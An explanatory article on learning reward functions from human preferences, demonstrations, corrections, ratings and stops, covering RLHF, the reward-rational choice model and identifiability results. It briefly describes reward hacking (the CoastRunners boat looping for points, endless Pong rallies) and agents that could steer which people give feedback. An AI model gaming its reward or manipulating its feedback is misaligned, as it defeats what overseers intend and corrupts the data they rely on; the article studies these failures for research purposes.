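# Learning Reward Functions Interactively from Human Preferences: How They Go Wrong and Which Data Are Safe to Learn From

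## How machines learn a reward function from people

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system infers its goal from what people do and say, instead of engineers writing the goal down. Engineers collect evidence of what people want, such as demonstrations, choices between two behaviours, corrections, ratings or presses of a stop button. They use this evidence to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to behaviour. A training algorithm then changes the system's behaviour to make that number as large as possible. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is one of the steps companies use to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. Other versions train robots and game-playing programs.

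Learning is interactive when the system acts while people are still teaching it, so its behaviour partly determines what they respond to. This helps because people can object to mistakes nobody foresaw. But a reward function estimated from limited human evidence will be wrong somewhere, and an algorithm that maximises the estimated reward tends to find behaviour for which the estimate is too high.

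### A robot, a door and a rug

Suppose a household robot with muddy wheels has to get from the kitchen to the front door, and a pale rug lies in the way. The *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how muddy its wheels are, and whether the rug is clean. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as rolling one step forward. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from the kitchen to the door. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It may pick with some randomness, so one policy can produce many trajectories.

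A *reward function* assigns a number to behaviour or outcomes. Suppose that for this household, reaching the door is worth 50 points, each step subtracts 1, and soiling the rug subtracts 15. The straight path crosses the rug in 4 steps and scores 50 − 4 − 15 = 31. The path around the rug takes 8 steps and scores 50 − 8 = 42. These numbers make up the *true reward*, the function that captures what the people concerned want. The true reward is a theoretical construct that nobody in the house has written down and nobody can observe directly.

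A policy's *regret* is how much less true reward it earns, on average, than the best possible policy. In the notation of Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is J* − J(π), where J(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns and J* is the most that any policy could earn. If the robot has only these two routes, the policy that goes round the rug has a regret of zero and the policy that crosses it has a regret of 11.

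If a programmer writes the reward by hand and forgets to account for the rug, crossing it scores 46 and going round still scores 42. A training algorithm that works perfectly will then learn to cross the rug and muddy it. Better training would not help, because the error is in the reward function.

### Why hand-written rewards fail

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard real case, in which an agent was trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners with the game's score as its reward. Most players think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the others, but the score counts targets hit along the route and does not measure progress round the course. The agent learned to steer the boat into an isolated lagoon and turn in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappear. The boat catches fire, rams other boats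 and goes the wrong way, but without finishing the course it scores on average 20 per cent more than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributes this to reward shaping, the practice of giving small bonus rewards on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which policy is best unless the bonuses are "potential-based", which the boat's were not. Potential-based means roughly that each bonus equals the change in some fixed score of the state, so the bonuses around a full circle add up to zero.

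People shape rewards because a reward that exactly matches the task often gives 1 for success and 0 for everything else, and an algorithm learns very slowly from that. So experts use trial and error to find a substitute that rewards more than final success. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed experts doing this under controlled conditions. The experts tended to judge how good each action is in its state, such as a boat hitting a target. But reinforcement learning adds the rewards up, so judgements that are sensible individually can together reward the wrong behaviour. Booth and colleagues also found that experts can fit a reward too closely to one training algorithm and its settings.

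Designers usually fix a flawed reward function by patching it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes how a designer starts with a simple proxy, watches the agent find an easy way to score well on it, adds a requirement, and repeats the process. Learning the reward from people automates part of this process, with a person available to object when the agent finds a new exploit.

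### The loop

The robot runs its current policy and produces trajectories, which are mostly poor at first. People respond to some of them. For example, a resident watches two recordings and picks the better one, or takes hold of the robot and pushes it off the rug. Engineers then adjust a *reward model*, usually a neural network, until it predicts people's responses. The reward model's output is the *learned reward*. Fitting the model requires a *human model*, which is an assumption about how a person's true reward produces the data they give. The usual human model assumes that people pick better options with exponentially higher probability.

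Next, a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that its trajectories score higher on the reward model. The changed policy produces trajectories that nobody has judged yet. People judge some of these too, and their answers go into the next fit of the reward model.

Modern reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A person could in principle score every move, but no one will sit through that much, so a reward model scores the moves when the person is not watching.

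In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the loop work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. Their agents never received the game score or the robot task's built-in reward. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then watched pairs of clips that were each one to two seconds long. For each pair, they picked the better clip, marked a tie, or said they could not compare the two. The team dropped the pairs that contractors could not compare. Each answer took three to five seconds. The team asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently. The team fitted several reward models and showed contractors the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most, but this way of choosing pairs made performance worse on some tasks.

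On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons per task brought the agents close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves with the true reward. The researchers knew the true reward, so they could measure success. Results were less consistent on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each, though the agents improved a good deal on most of them. In Qbert, agents trained on human answers failed to beat the first level, perhaps because such short clips of that game are hard to understand. In the driving game Enduro, they did better than the same kind of agent trained on the real score, because the contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. Each of these human-feedback results comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks mean little.

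In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to flip over backwards, land upright and repeat, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. It is not clear how anyone would write a reward function for that by hand. The approach was also cheap. The team estimated that an Atari run cost about $36 in labour, at the US minimum wage, and $25 in computing.

The loop starts weakly because an agent that begins by acting at random produces clips that are all much alike, so the person comparing them can convey little. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), addresses this by first training the agent to imitate expert demonstrations, then training a reward model on both demonstrations and comparisons.

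### Three ways to arrange learning and optimising

Designers can *learn once and then optimise*. People give their data, and engineers fit the reward model, freeze it, and only then train the policy. The advantage is that the policy cannot affect the data, but the reward model learns only from old behaviour. Christiano and colleagues also tried this version, collecting all the comparisons (simulated ones here) at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so the rallies went on without end. The reward model had captured part of the true reward, and training maximised that part. The team concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

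They can instead *alternate in rounds*, collecting data, fitting the reward model, optimising against it, and then collecting data on the new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues' main method works this way, although its rounds overlapped because acting, comparing and fitting ran at the same time. The team asked for fewer comparisons per hour as training went on. Within each round, the algorithm treats the current reward model as fixed, so it gets no extra reward for changing what people will answer next.

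The third arrangement, *one continuing life*, lacks this last protection. Armstrong and colleagues study an agent that learns its reward function while acting to maximise it. The reward function it learns depends on its whole history, including its own actions, and the agent takes this into account when choosing how to act. Human feedback therefore becomes something the agent can optimise. For example, a robot might score better by asking whichever resident cares least about rugs.

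### How developers train language models from preferences in 2026

For a language model, the state is the user's prompt, the action is usually the entire response, and the reward model gives the whole response one number. The classic recipe, which OpenAI published with its InstructGPT model in 2022, has three stages. As Lambert summarises it, developers first fine-tune a model on roughly 10,000 example answers, then train a reward model on pairs of answers to some 33,000 prompts, and finally run reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts, with a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point.

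By 2026 this is one component of a longer process that runs over many rounds, and the leading developers do not publish the details. Those who buy human comparisons prefer to collect them on outputs of their own current models, because pairs from unrelated models are less useful for training. Data vendors typically deliver in weekly batches over about six weeks. Many products also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but companies differ in whether they train on the clicks or only use them to evaluate their models.

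Some developers leave out the separate reward model, for example by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from the preferred and rejected answers. When a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, the reward often comes from that check. Other AI models now do much of the judging, sometimes using a rubric, which is a checklist for the specific prompt. Price is a large part of the reason. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. It is not obvious that AI data is better for reward learning, because collecting more data averages out noise but does not remove bias.

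Two recipes from autumn 2026 show how far removed people can be from the training signal. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes reinforcement learning against an existing open reward model, with a penalty for long answers. The prompts come from a public collection of human comparisons, but the team did not use the human labels in this training. *Bathys* (2026), on an AI search agent, describes an offline stage that learns from whole trajectories labelled good or bad, followed by online reinforcement learning. Part of its "preference" data contrasts a stronger model's searches with poor ones, which requires no human choice.

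In the *Rufus-Air* recipe, the policy trains on its own fresh outputs, which engineers call on-policy or online training. The word "online" causes confusion here because the reward model stays fixed during this training. The reward model is learned once, and the policy is then optimised against it.

### What "safe to learn from" means

A data type is *safe to learn from*, for a given use, if a system that optimises the resulting learned reward has low regret under the true reward. Outside benchmarks, the true reward is unavailable, so no one can check this directly, but evaluators can ask five narrower questions instead.

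1. Does the data type carry enough information for the intended use? A resident who prefers the eight-step way round to the four-step way across has revealed that a soiled rug costs more than four steps. Whether it costs 5 or 500, that choice leaves open. Information also comes at different speeds: Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that one comparison between trajectories conveys far less than a demonstration, where the learner observes the person's action at every step.

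2. Does it survive a wrong human model? Bıyık also notes that people often demonstrate badly, because remote control is awkward, the robot has many joints or their own attention runs out. A learner that assumes near-perfect demonstrations will take a clumsy swerve over the corner of the rug as evidence that mud is acceptable.

3. Can people see what they judge? If the camera hangs from the ceiling and the picture is grainy, the resident may approve a trajectory that left mud on the rug.

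4. Does the learned reward survive optimisation? A reward model may rank everyday behaviour well and still go wrong on the unusual behaviour that hard training brings out, as with the endless rallies in Pong.

5. Can the learner influence the data? A robot that selects whom to ask, or which recordings to show, has some hold over the answers.

None of these questions can be answered for a data type in the abstract. From the resident's single choice, the reward model might learn a rug penalty of 5 when the true penalty is 15. The error does no harm in that hallway, where the robot still goes round the rug, as it should. But in a flat where the way round takes ten extra steps, the robot would cross the rug, and the household would be 5 points worse off by the true reward. A penalty of 500 would have fitted the same choice equally well. It would do no harm in the first two homes, but in a third,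 where the detour takes thirty extra steps, the robot would still go round, at a regret of 15. Someone who tested the robot only in the first hallway would have seen perfect behaviour with either penalty.

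## Feedback as a choice among options

When a resident steers the robot round the rug, the learner observes the action but doesn't receive a numerical reward. It needs a human model to infer a reward function from what the resident did, and researchers have mostly built a different model for each type of data. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposed one model for nearly all of these types. It treats feedback as a choice among several options, in which the person tends to pick one that scores well under their true reward function. The options are obvious in a comparison, where both are shown on a screen, but less so when someone hits a stop button, where the other option was to leave it alone.

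The model needs a *choice set*, which is the set of options the learner assumes the person had. It also needs a *grounding*, which translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function scores trajectories and cannot score a shove or a sentence directly. Finally, it makes the usual assumption of *Boltzmann rationality*, that the probability of a person choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward.

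### The formula, worked through on the rug

The probability that a person picks option c, if their true reward function is r, is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here ψ is the grounding, so ψ(c) is the trajectory that option c stands for, and r(ψ(c)) is that trajectory's total reward. If an option stands for many trajectories, r(ψ(c)) is the average of their total rewards. The sum in the denominator runs over every option c′ in the choice set, so the probabilities add up to one. The parameter β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks the better option.

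The learner then applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) = P(c | r) · P(r) / Z

P(r) is the probability the learner assigns to r before the choice, and P(r | c) is the probability it assigns afterwards. Z is the sum of P(c | r) · P(r) over all the candidate reward functions.

Suppose the learner has two hypotheses about the household, with smaller numbers than before to simplify the arithmetic. Under hypothesis A, crossing the rug is worth −2 and going round is worth −1, so the resident minds the mud. Under hypothesis B, crossing is worth 0 and going round is still worth −1, so the resident minds only the detour. The learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for each hypothesis, then observes the resident going round.

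With β = 1, the probability of going round under A is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)), which is 0.73. Under B it is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(0)), which is 0.27. The priors are equal, so they cancel, and the learner now gives A a probability of 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.27) = 0.73. With β = 3, the same calculation gives 0.95.

So β controls how much the learner infers from one choice. In this example, three trips round the rug at β = 1 also bring A to 0.95, the same as one trip at β = 3. With β = 0 the person chooses at random, and the learner stays at 0.5 whatever it sees. As β grows without limit, the person always picks the best option, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option must score at least as well as every other option in the set. A single trip round the rug then rules out B. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option, so the learner would draw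 the opposite conclusion from the same choice.

Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, settling for an option that is good enough. Suppose the learner knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best option on average. Many patterns of choice would produce that shortfall. The Boltzmann formula gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that builds in the least extra information, and each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. If A is true and β is 1, the resident takes the worse route 27 per cent of the time and loses 1 point each time, so the average shortfall is 0.27. At β = 3 it is about 0.05. This is a good argument for using the formula when nothing else is known, but it is not evidence that people's mistakes follow this pattern.

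Nobody can run this update over every possible neural network, so engineers usually fit the one reward model that makes the collected choices most probable. For choices between two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. Christiano and colleagues fitted it to their contractors' answers.

### Eight data types as choices

Jeon and colleagues fit these data types, among others, into the model:

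| Data type | Choice set | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Each option is already a trajectory |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have demonstrated | Each option is already a trajectory |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent to pass through the point the push moves it to |
| Stop | Press the button, or do nothing | Pressing: the path so far, then standing still until time runs out. Doing nothing: the path the robot was going to take |
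| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | +1: what the robot did. −1: what the person had expected it to do |
| Language | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | All trajectories that fit the instruction, with equal weight |
| Hand-written (proxy) reward | Every reward function the designer might have written | What the robot does in the training environment when it optimises that function |
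| State people left behind | Every state the room could have been in | All human histories that end in that state, with equal weight |

**Demonstrations.** The table treats a whole demonstration as one choice among all possible trajectories. Many researchers instead treat it as a series of choices, one for each step, as Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) do in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. At each state the demonstrator picks an action, and the formula compares the actions by their *Q-values*. An action's Q-value is the total reward a person can expect from taking it and from everything that comes later. Larian and colleagues point out that if the person is perfectly rational, one demonstration places many constraints on the reward function, whereas a comparison, a correction or a stop places only one.

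A person can correct a robot by pushing it, but the learner has to guess what a push at one moment implies for the rest of the path. Jeon and colleagues keep the start and end points fixed and look for the path closest to the original that goes through the point the robot was pushed to. Their measure of closeness ties neighbouring points together, so the path bends smoothly.

Larian and colleagues use a simpler model, in which the choice set contains only the original path and the corrected one. Jeon and colleagues list this separately and call it an "improvement". The difference matters if a tired resident pushes the robot only halfway off the rug. If the choice set is every possible push, the learner takes the push as evidence that halfway was about right. If it contains only the two paths, the learner infers only that halfway off is better than fully on.

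**Stops.** Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced the two-option model of a stop in *The Off-Switch Game*. Their robot can take a single action, whose value to the person it does not know, and being off is worth 0. They mainly studied whether such a robot would leave its off switch working, rather than what a press reveals about the reward. Their β scale is reversed, so 0 means perfectly rational and infinity means random. Jeon and colleagues extended the single action to a whole trajectory.

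The extension gives odd results in the muddy hallway. Under the household's true reward, letting the robot cross the rug scores 31. Stopping it after one step scores −1 if standing still has zero reward, because the robot never reaches the door. A resident who chose by this formula would therefore almost never press the button. If the resident does press it, a learner with a high β infers that the penalty for soiling the rug is more than 47, when the true penalty is 15. The resident presumably meant to stop the robot and then send it around the rug, but the choice set does not include that option.

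**Reward and punishment.** Experiments show that people reward and punish a robot according to how it did compared with what they expected, so treating +1 and −1 as amounts of reward and adding them up would be simple but inaccurate. The same clumsy drive across the hallway could earn a +1 in the robot's first week and a −1 in its tenth, when the person expects more. Jeon and colleagues therefore ground a punishment in the trajectory the person had expected. The learner has to estimate that trajectory, which it may never have observed.

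**Language.** The instruction "avoid the rug" fits every trajectory that stays off the rug, including one where the robot never leaves the kitchen. A literal learner has no reason to prefer going to the door, but a learner using the choice model does, because a resident who wanted the robot to stay put had a better instruction available, such as "stay there". Linguists call this kind of inference *pragmatic*, and Jeon and colleagues show that their model of language is equivalent to a standard account of it, the rational speech acts model.

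**Hand-written rewards.** *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats even a hand-written reward function as evidence. In its example, an engineer designs a reward for a robot that will drive over grass and dirt paths, and the robot later comes across lava. The engineer chose that reward because it produced good driving on grass and dirt, but a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same driving there. So if the learner gave the two rewards equal probability before seeing the engineer's choice, it should still do so afterward, even though the engineer wrote only one of them.

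The same reasoning helps the programmer who forgot about the rug. If the programmer tested the robot only in bare hallways, the written reward provides no evidence about rugs, so the robot stays uncertain about them, which is better than being sure they do not matter. Uncertainty alone does not keep the rug clean, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine it with a cautious planner that avoids places where the reward could turn out to be very low.

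Calculating the denominator requires a lot of computation, because finding the robot's behaviour under each reward the engineer might have written is a separate planning problem. One of the paper's shortcuts is to run the robot on the written reward in the training environment, treat the resulting behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and learn from those demonstrations in the usual way.

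**The state people left behind.** An intact vase in a busy room suggests that the people there have been careful with it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) built a learner on this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. In one test, the robot is told only to reach a purple door, and a vase stands in the way. The learner infers that people who did not care about vases would probably have broken this one by now, so the robot goes around it. In another, the learner sees two apples in a basket and infers that it should pick more.

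These were small grid worlds, and the learner had an exact model of how they worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later extended the idea to simulated robots, using neural networks to reconstruct what probably happened beforehand. Its algorithm could reproduce a skill from a single snapshot of a robot performing it.

This data type fits the choice model less well than the others. Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to the present state, so likely histories count for more. The version in the table weights every history equally, even absurd ones in which people wander at random. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Neither calculation helps with places people had no reason to go. When Shah and colleagues put the vase far from any sensible human route, and the learner knew where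 the person had started, it inferred almost no penalty for breaking the vase, and the robot broke it. Similarly, a clean rug is evidence of what people want only if people with muddy boots had some reason to cross it.

### Options on show and options the learner has to guess

In a comparison, the choice set is *explicit*, and the learner knows the options because the system displayed them. In a demonstration, it is *implicit*, so the learner has to assume what else the person could have done.

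Explicit sets are safer to interpret because the learner's assumption about which options the person had can be wrong. Suppose a chair was blocking the way across the rug when the resident went round. Going round was then the only option, so its probability was 1 under both hypotheses and the learner should have stayed at 0.5. A learner that does not know about the chair moves to 0.73. This particular mistake cannot happen when the resident chooses between two recordings on a screen.

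An explicit set is limited to the options someone thought to show. If the paths in both recordings cross the rug, no answer can reveal that going round it is better. By contrast, a resident who demonstrates a path has, in effect, searched all the paths through the house, which are too many to show, and found a good one. The learner does not need to have thought of that path first.

Large implicit sets also make the formula hard to compute, because its denominator has one term for every option. For a demonstration by a robot arm, the options are all the movements the arm could make. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) argue in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* that computing this denominator is often unworkable when the reward model is a neural network. They also point out that a single choice of the best option cannot express a ranking or a demonstration of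 what not to do.

Brown and colleagues instead use only trajectories that the system has recorded. They rank good demonstrations above everything the robot has done so far and bad ones below it. The learner turns each ranking into a set of Boltzmann choices, in which each trajectory is chosen over those ranked below it. This keeps the sums short, but it adds the assumption that the robot's own attempts are better than the bad demonstrations and worse than the good ones. In one of their four test environments, where the robot has to avoid walking off a cliff, its early attempts were often as bad as the bad demonstrations, so they had to change the ranking. Their scheme also has no worked-out version for language, for pushes of the kind in the table, or for the state of a room, so neither framework covers everything the other does.

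### Several kinds of feedback at once

Once every data type has a likelihood, the learner can in principle combine the types by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate β for each type. For example, a resident might demonstrate a route, push the robot and stop it on different days, and the learner would use all three to update the same beliefs.

Multiplying is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues note that this assumption fails when a person can choose which kind of feedback to give. If a resident stops the robot when they could have pushed it instead, their choice not to push is also evidence about the reward. Jeon and colleagues call the choice between kinds of feedback the *meta-choice*. They model it with the same formula, using the kinds of feedback as the options and a second parameter, β₀, to describe how well the person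 chooses among them.

Jeon and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot crossing a grid with lava, where the simulated person could either correct the robot or turn it off. In one layout every available correction led through the lava, so turning the robot off was the sensible response. A learner that took into account which kind of feedback the person chose became more confident that lava is bad and had lower regret in new environments. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a learner that assumed the choice was deliberate did badly. They advise dropping that assumption for people who seem to choose poorly between kinds of feedback, which could easily include a resident who always uses the stop button because it is the only control they remember.

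### Separate likelihoods for ratings and stops

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Bayesian update but does not require every data type to be a choice. It gives each type its own likelihood and multiplies the likelihoods to infer a single reward function, so nobody has to decide by hand how much a rating should count against a demonstration. The paper argues that converting all feedback into a common form, such as comparisons, can discard information, and that some feedback cannot be converted at all. It still uses Boltzmann formulas for comparisons and for demonstrations, which it splits into steps, so it differs from the choice-based approach mainly in how it treats ratings and stops.

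A rating is hard to treat as a choice. The person picks one of, say, five labels, but it is unclear which trajectory "three stars" stands for. Converting ratings into comparisons instead loses information. If two drives both get four stars, neither wins, and the comparison doesn't record that the person thought both were fairly good.

Baur and colleagues use a standard statistical model, the *ordered logit*. The person has a noisy impression of how good a trajectory was, and a series of cutpoints divides the scale of impressions into ratings. The probability of rating k for a trajectory ξ (xi) is

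P(k | ξ, R) = F(κₖ − R(ξ)) − F(κₖ₋₁ − R(ξ))

R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward, κₖ (kappa) is the cutpoint between ratings k and k + 1, and F is the logistic function, F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The cutpoint below the lowest rating is minus infinity, and the one above the highest is plus infinity. The cutpoints do not have to be evenly spaced, so moving from four stars to five can take a larger increase in reward than moving from two to three.

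The cutpoints strongly affect how much the learner infers from a rating. Suppose the robot crosses the rug and the resident gives it the lowest rating. Crossing is worth −2 under hypothesis A and 0 under hypothesis B, again with equal priors. If the lowest cutpoint is at −1.5, the low rating has probability 0.62 under A and 0.18 under B, and the learner's belief in A rises to 0.77. A harsh rater, whose lowest cutpoint might be at +0.5, would give the lowest rating with probability 0.92 under A and 0.62 under B, so the belief in A would rise only to 0.60.

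For stops, Baur and colleagues model *when* the person presses the button. At each step they calculate how much worse the robot's action was than the best action available, using Q-values. These losses accumulate, and the more the robot has lost, the likelier the person is to stop it. If the person has not pressed the button before step τ (tau), the probability of pressing it at that step is

h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · (Δ(τ) + ρ · Δ(τ−1) + ρ² · Δ(τ−2) + …))

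Δ(τ) (delta) is the loss at step τ, and λ (lambda) is larger for less forgiving people. The number ρ (rho) is between 0 and 1 and controls how quickly earlier mistakes fade. The probability that the stop comes at step τ is h(τ) multiplied by the probability of no stop at any earlier step. If a recording ends without a stop, the learner uses the probability of no stop up to that point, since the person might still have pressed the button later.

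The timing of a stop can reverse what the learner concludes from it, as two new hypotheses show. The resident minds the mud either strongly, so that each step across the rug loses 1 point, or mildly, so that each step loses 0.2. The priors are equal, λ is 1 and nothing fades. A stop at the first step has probability 0.63 if the resident minds strongly and 0.18 if mildly, so the learner's belief in "strongly" rises to 0.78. A stop at the third step has probability 0.05 if the resident minds strongly, because such a person would almost certainly have acted sooner, and 0.25 if mildly, so the belief in "strongly" falls to 0.16. In the two-option model of a stop, by contrast, the timing matters only because it determines where the robot is left standing.

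This model also makes strong assumptions. If the robot has made no mistakes under some reward function, the losses are zero and so is the probability of a stop. Taken literally, the model would permanently rule out that reward function after a single accidental press. The Boltzmann model, by contrast, always gives an accidental press some probability.

It is also unclear whether people stop robots in this way. Baur and colleagues used only simulated feedback, generated from the same kinds of formula that the learner assumes, although they also tested what happens when the settings are wrong. In their simulations ρ was 0.1, so a mistake lost nine tenths of its weight after one step. Real residents may hold mistakes against the robot for longer. They also differ in patience, and an early stop could come from someone who hates muddy rugs or from someone who is quick to press buttons. Doubling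 λ and halving every loss leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no number of stops can distinguish these two explanations unless the designers know λ from another source.

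## What each data type cannot reveal about the reward

The confusion between impatience and a hatred of muddy rugs is a case of *partial identifiability*, in which several reward functions fit the data equally well, however much data there is. Every data type has this problem to some degree. Theorists study it by assuming unlimited data and a perfect model of human behavior. Real learners have limited data and imperfect models, so they will usually learn less about the reward than the theory allows.

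### Rewards that fit the same data

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data type as a mathematical function. Its input is a reward function, and its output is the unlimited data that a person with that reward would produce. If two reward functions have the same output, no learner can tell them apart from that data alone. A data type therefore sorts all possible reward functions into groups, and a learner can at most find out which group contains the true reward.

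Whether this matters depends on the use. Let g(R) be whatever the designers want to compute from a reward R, such as the best policy for a particular home. The data is sufficient for that use if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. In other words, rewards that the learner cannot tell apart must all lead to the same result.

A resident who always picks the best route goes round the rug in the original hallway whether the rug penalty is 5, 15 or 500. The three penalties are therefore in one group, and the data is sufficient for that hallway. It is insufficient for the flat where the way round takes ten extra steps, however many trips through the hallway are recorded.

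These groups also let us compare data types. If every group of one data type fits inside some group of another, the first is at least as informative. Some pairs can't be ranked, because each type lets us separate rewards that we can't tell apart using the other. Processing the data can't make it more informative, because anything computed from it has groups at least as large. For example, the Q-values (the expected total reward of each action) determine what a rational person would demonstrate, so no demonstration can separate two rewards with the same Q-values.

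### Two changes that can go unnoticed

**Potential shaping.** Most of this theory uses *discounting*, in which a reward t steps in the future counts for only γᵗ of its face value. The discount factor γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. To shape a reward, pick any number Φ(s) (phi) for each state s, called its potential, with 0 for states where the task has ended. The new reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′ is

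R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, the hallway has a potential of 10, and the kitchen and the door have potentials of 0. Shaping then adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for entering the hallway and subtracts 10 from the reward for going from the hallway to the door. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 9 and the two cancel. If the robot stays in the hallway for an extra step, shaping subtracts 1 for that step, and the total change is still 9 − 0.9 − 8.1 = 0. In general, shaping changes the total reward of every endless trajectory by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so it never changes which of two routes from the same start is better.

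**Redistribution over successor states.** An action can lead to different states by chance, and the reward may depend on which state the robot reaches. *S′-redistribution* changes the rewards for reaching these states but keeps their probability-weighted average the same.

Demonstrations cannot distinguish between rewards that have the same average over an action's possible results. Suppose that when the robot steps onto a polished floor, it skids left or right with equal chance. A reward of 1 for either result averages 1, and so does a reward of 10 for left and −8 for right. Someone deciding whether to take the step cares only about the average, so both rewards lead to the same demonstrations. But if a wheel wears down and the robot skids left only 10 per cent of the time, the averages become 1 and −6.2. If standing still is worth 0, the robot should now take the step under the first reward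 and avoid it under the second.

Comparisons can expose this difference. A resident who compares a recording of a left skid with one of a right skid has no preference under the rewards (1, 1) and a strong one under (10, −8). The comparison is therefore evidence of how people value each result, which demonstrations don't provide because they are only evidence of which gambles people accept.

### What stays open for each data type

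Skalse and colleagues worked out, for several data types, what remains unknown about the reward even with unlimited data. In the table, *noisy* means that people choose by the Boltzmann formula with a known β, and *noiseless* means that they always choose the better option. A *fragment* is a stretch of a trajectory that can have any length and start anywhere, whereas a whole trajectory begins in one of the normal starting states. A *transition* is one step, consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

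| Data type | What stays open | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states people visit, and nearly everything about other states | Yes, if people show every best action |
| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping, redistribution, and the rewards of transitions the robot can never reach | Yes |
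| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | The scale of the reward and the rewards of impossible transitions. In some environments, also changes that keep all rewards in the same order and zero at zero | Not always |
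| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least the scale, potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions. The full extent is unknown | Not always |

Noisy comparisons of fragments look almost perfect because the theory lets people compare anything with anything, even a single step with an empty recording. Real comparisons are much more restricted. People who judge language models usually compare two answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would not change any of their choices, so those choices cannot reveal the constant for each prompt. This does no harm when the model is choosing between answers to one prompt, but a score of 7 on one prompt cannot be compared with a score of 5 on another.

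Optimal and noisy demonstrations both suffice for finding a best policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that noisy demonstrations also determine the order of all policies from best to worst, while optimal demonstrations do so only in special cases. This order matters because training often stops at a policy that is good but not the best. Suppose the robot never discovers the way round the rug, and has to choose between crossing it in 4 steps and wandering for 50 steps on clean floor. Crossing is far better if the rug penalty is 5 and far worse if it is 500, but optimal demonstrations in the original hallway fit both penalties.

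### Why mistakes are informative

People who make mistakes reveal more about the reward than people who do not, because under the Boltzmann formula mistakes become less frequent as the difference in reward between the options grows. With β = 1, people pick the better of two routes 73 per cent of the time if it is ahead by 1 point, and 95 per cent of the time if it is ahead by 3. A learner can calculate the difference from these frequencies. If someone always picks the better route, the learner can infer which route is better but not by how much.

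A ranking of results does not show how much better one result is than another, which the robot needs to know when it decides whether to take a risk. Suppose a resident ranks a quick clean trip above a slow clean trip, and a slow clean trip above a muddy rug. Values of 10, 5 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 9 and 0. A shortcut past the rug gives a quick clean trip 70 per cent of the time and a muddy rug otherwise, so it is worth 7 on average with either set of values. The robot should take the shortcut if the slow trip is worth 5 and avoid it if the slow trip is worth 9.

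People can also reveal the relative sizes of rewards when they choose without mistakes. If the recordings include detours of many lengths, a resident might prefer a muddy rug to 16 extra steps but prefer 14 extra steps to a muddy rug. These choices show that the resident considers a muddy rug as bad as somewhere between 14 and 16 extra steps. Designers can also ask people to choose between gambles, such as a guaranteed slow trip or the 70 per cent shortcut. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free choices between all such gambles determine the reward except for its scale, potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of unreachable transitions.

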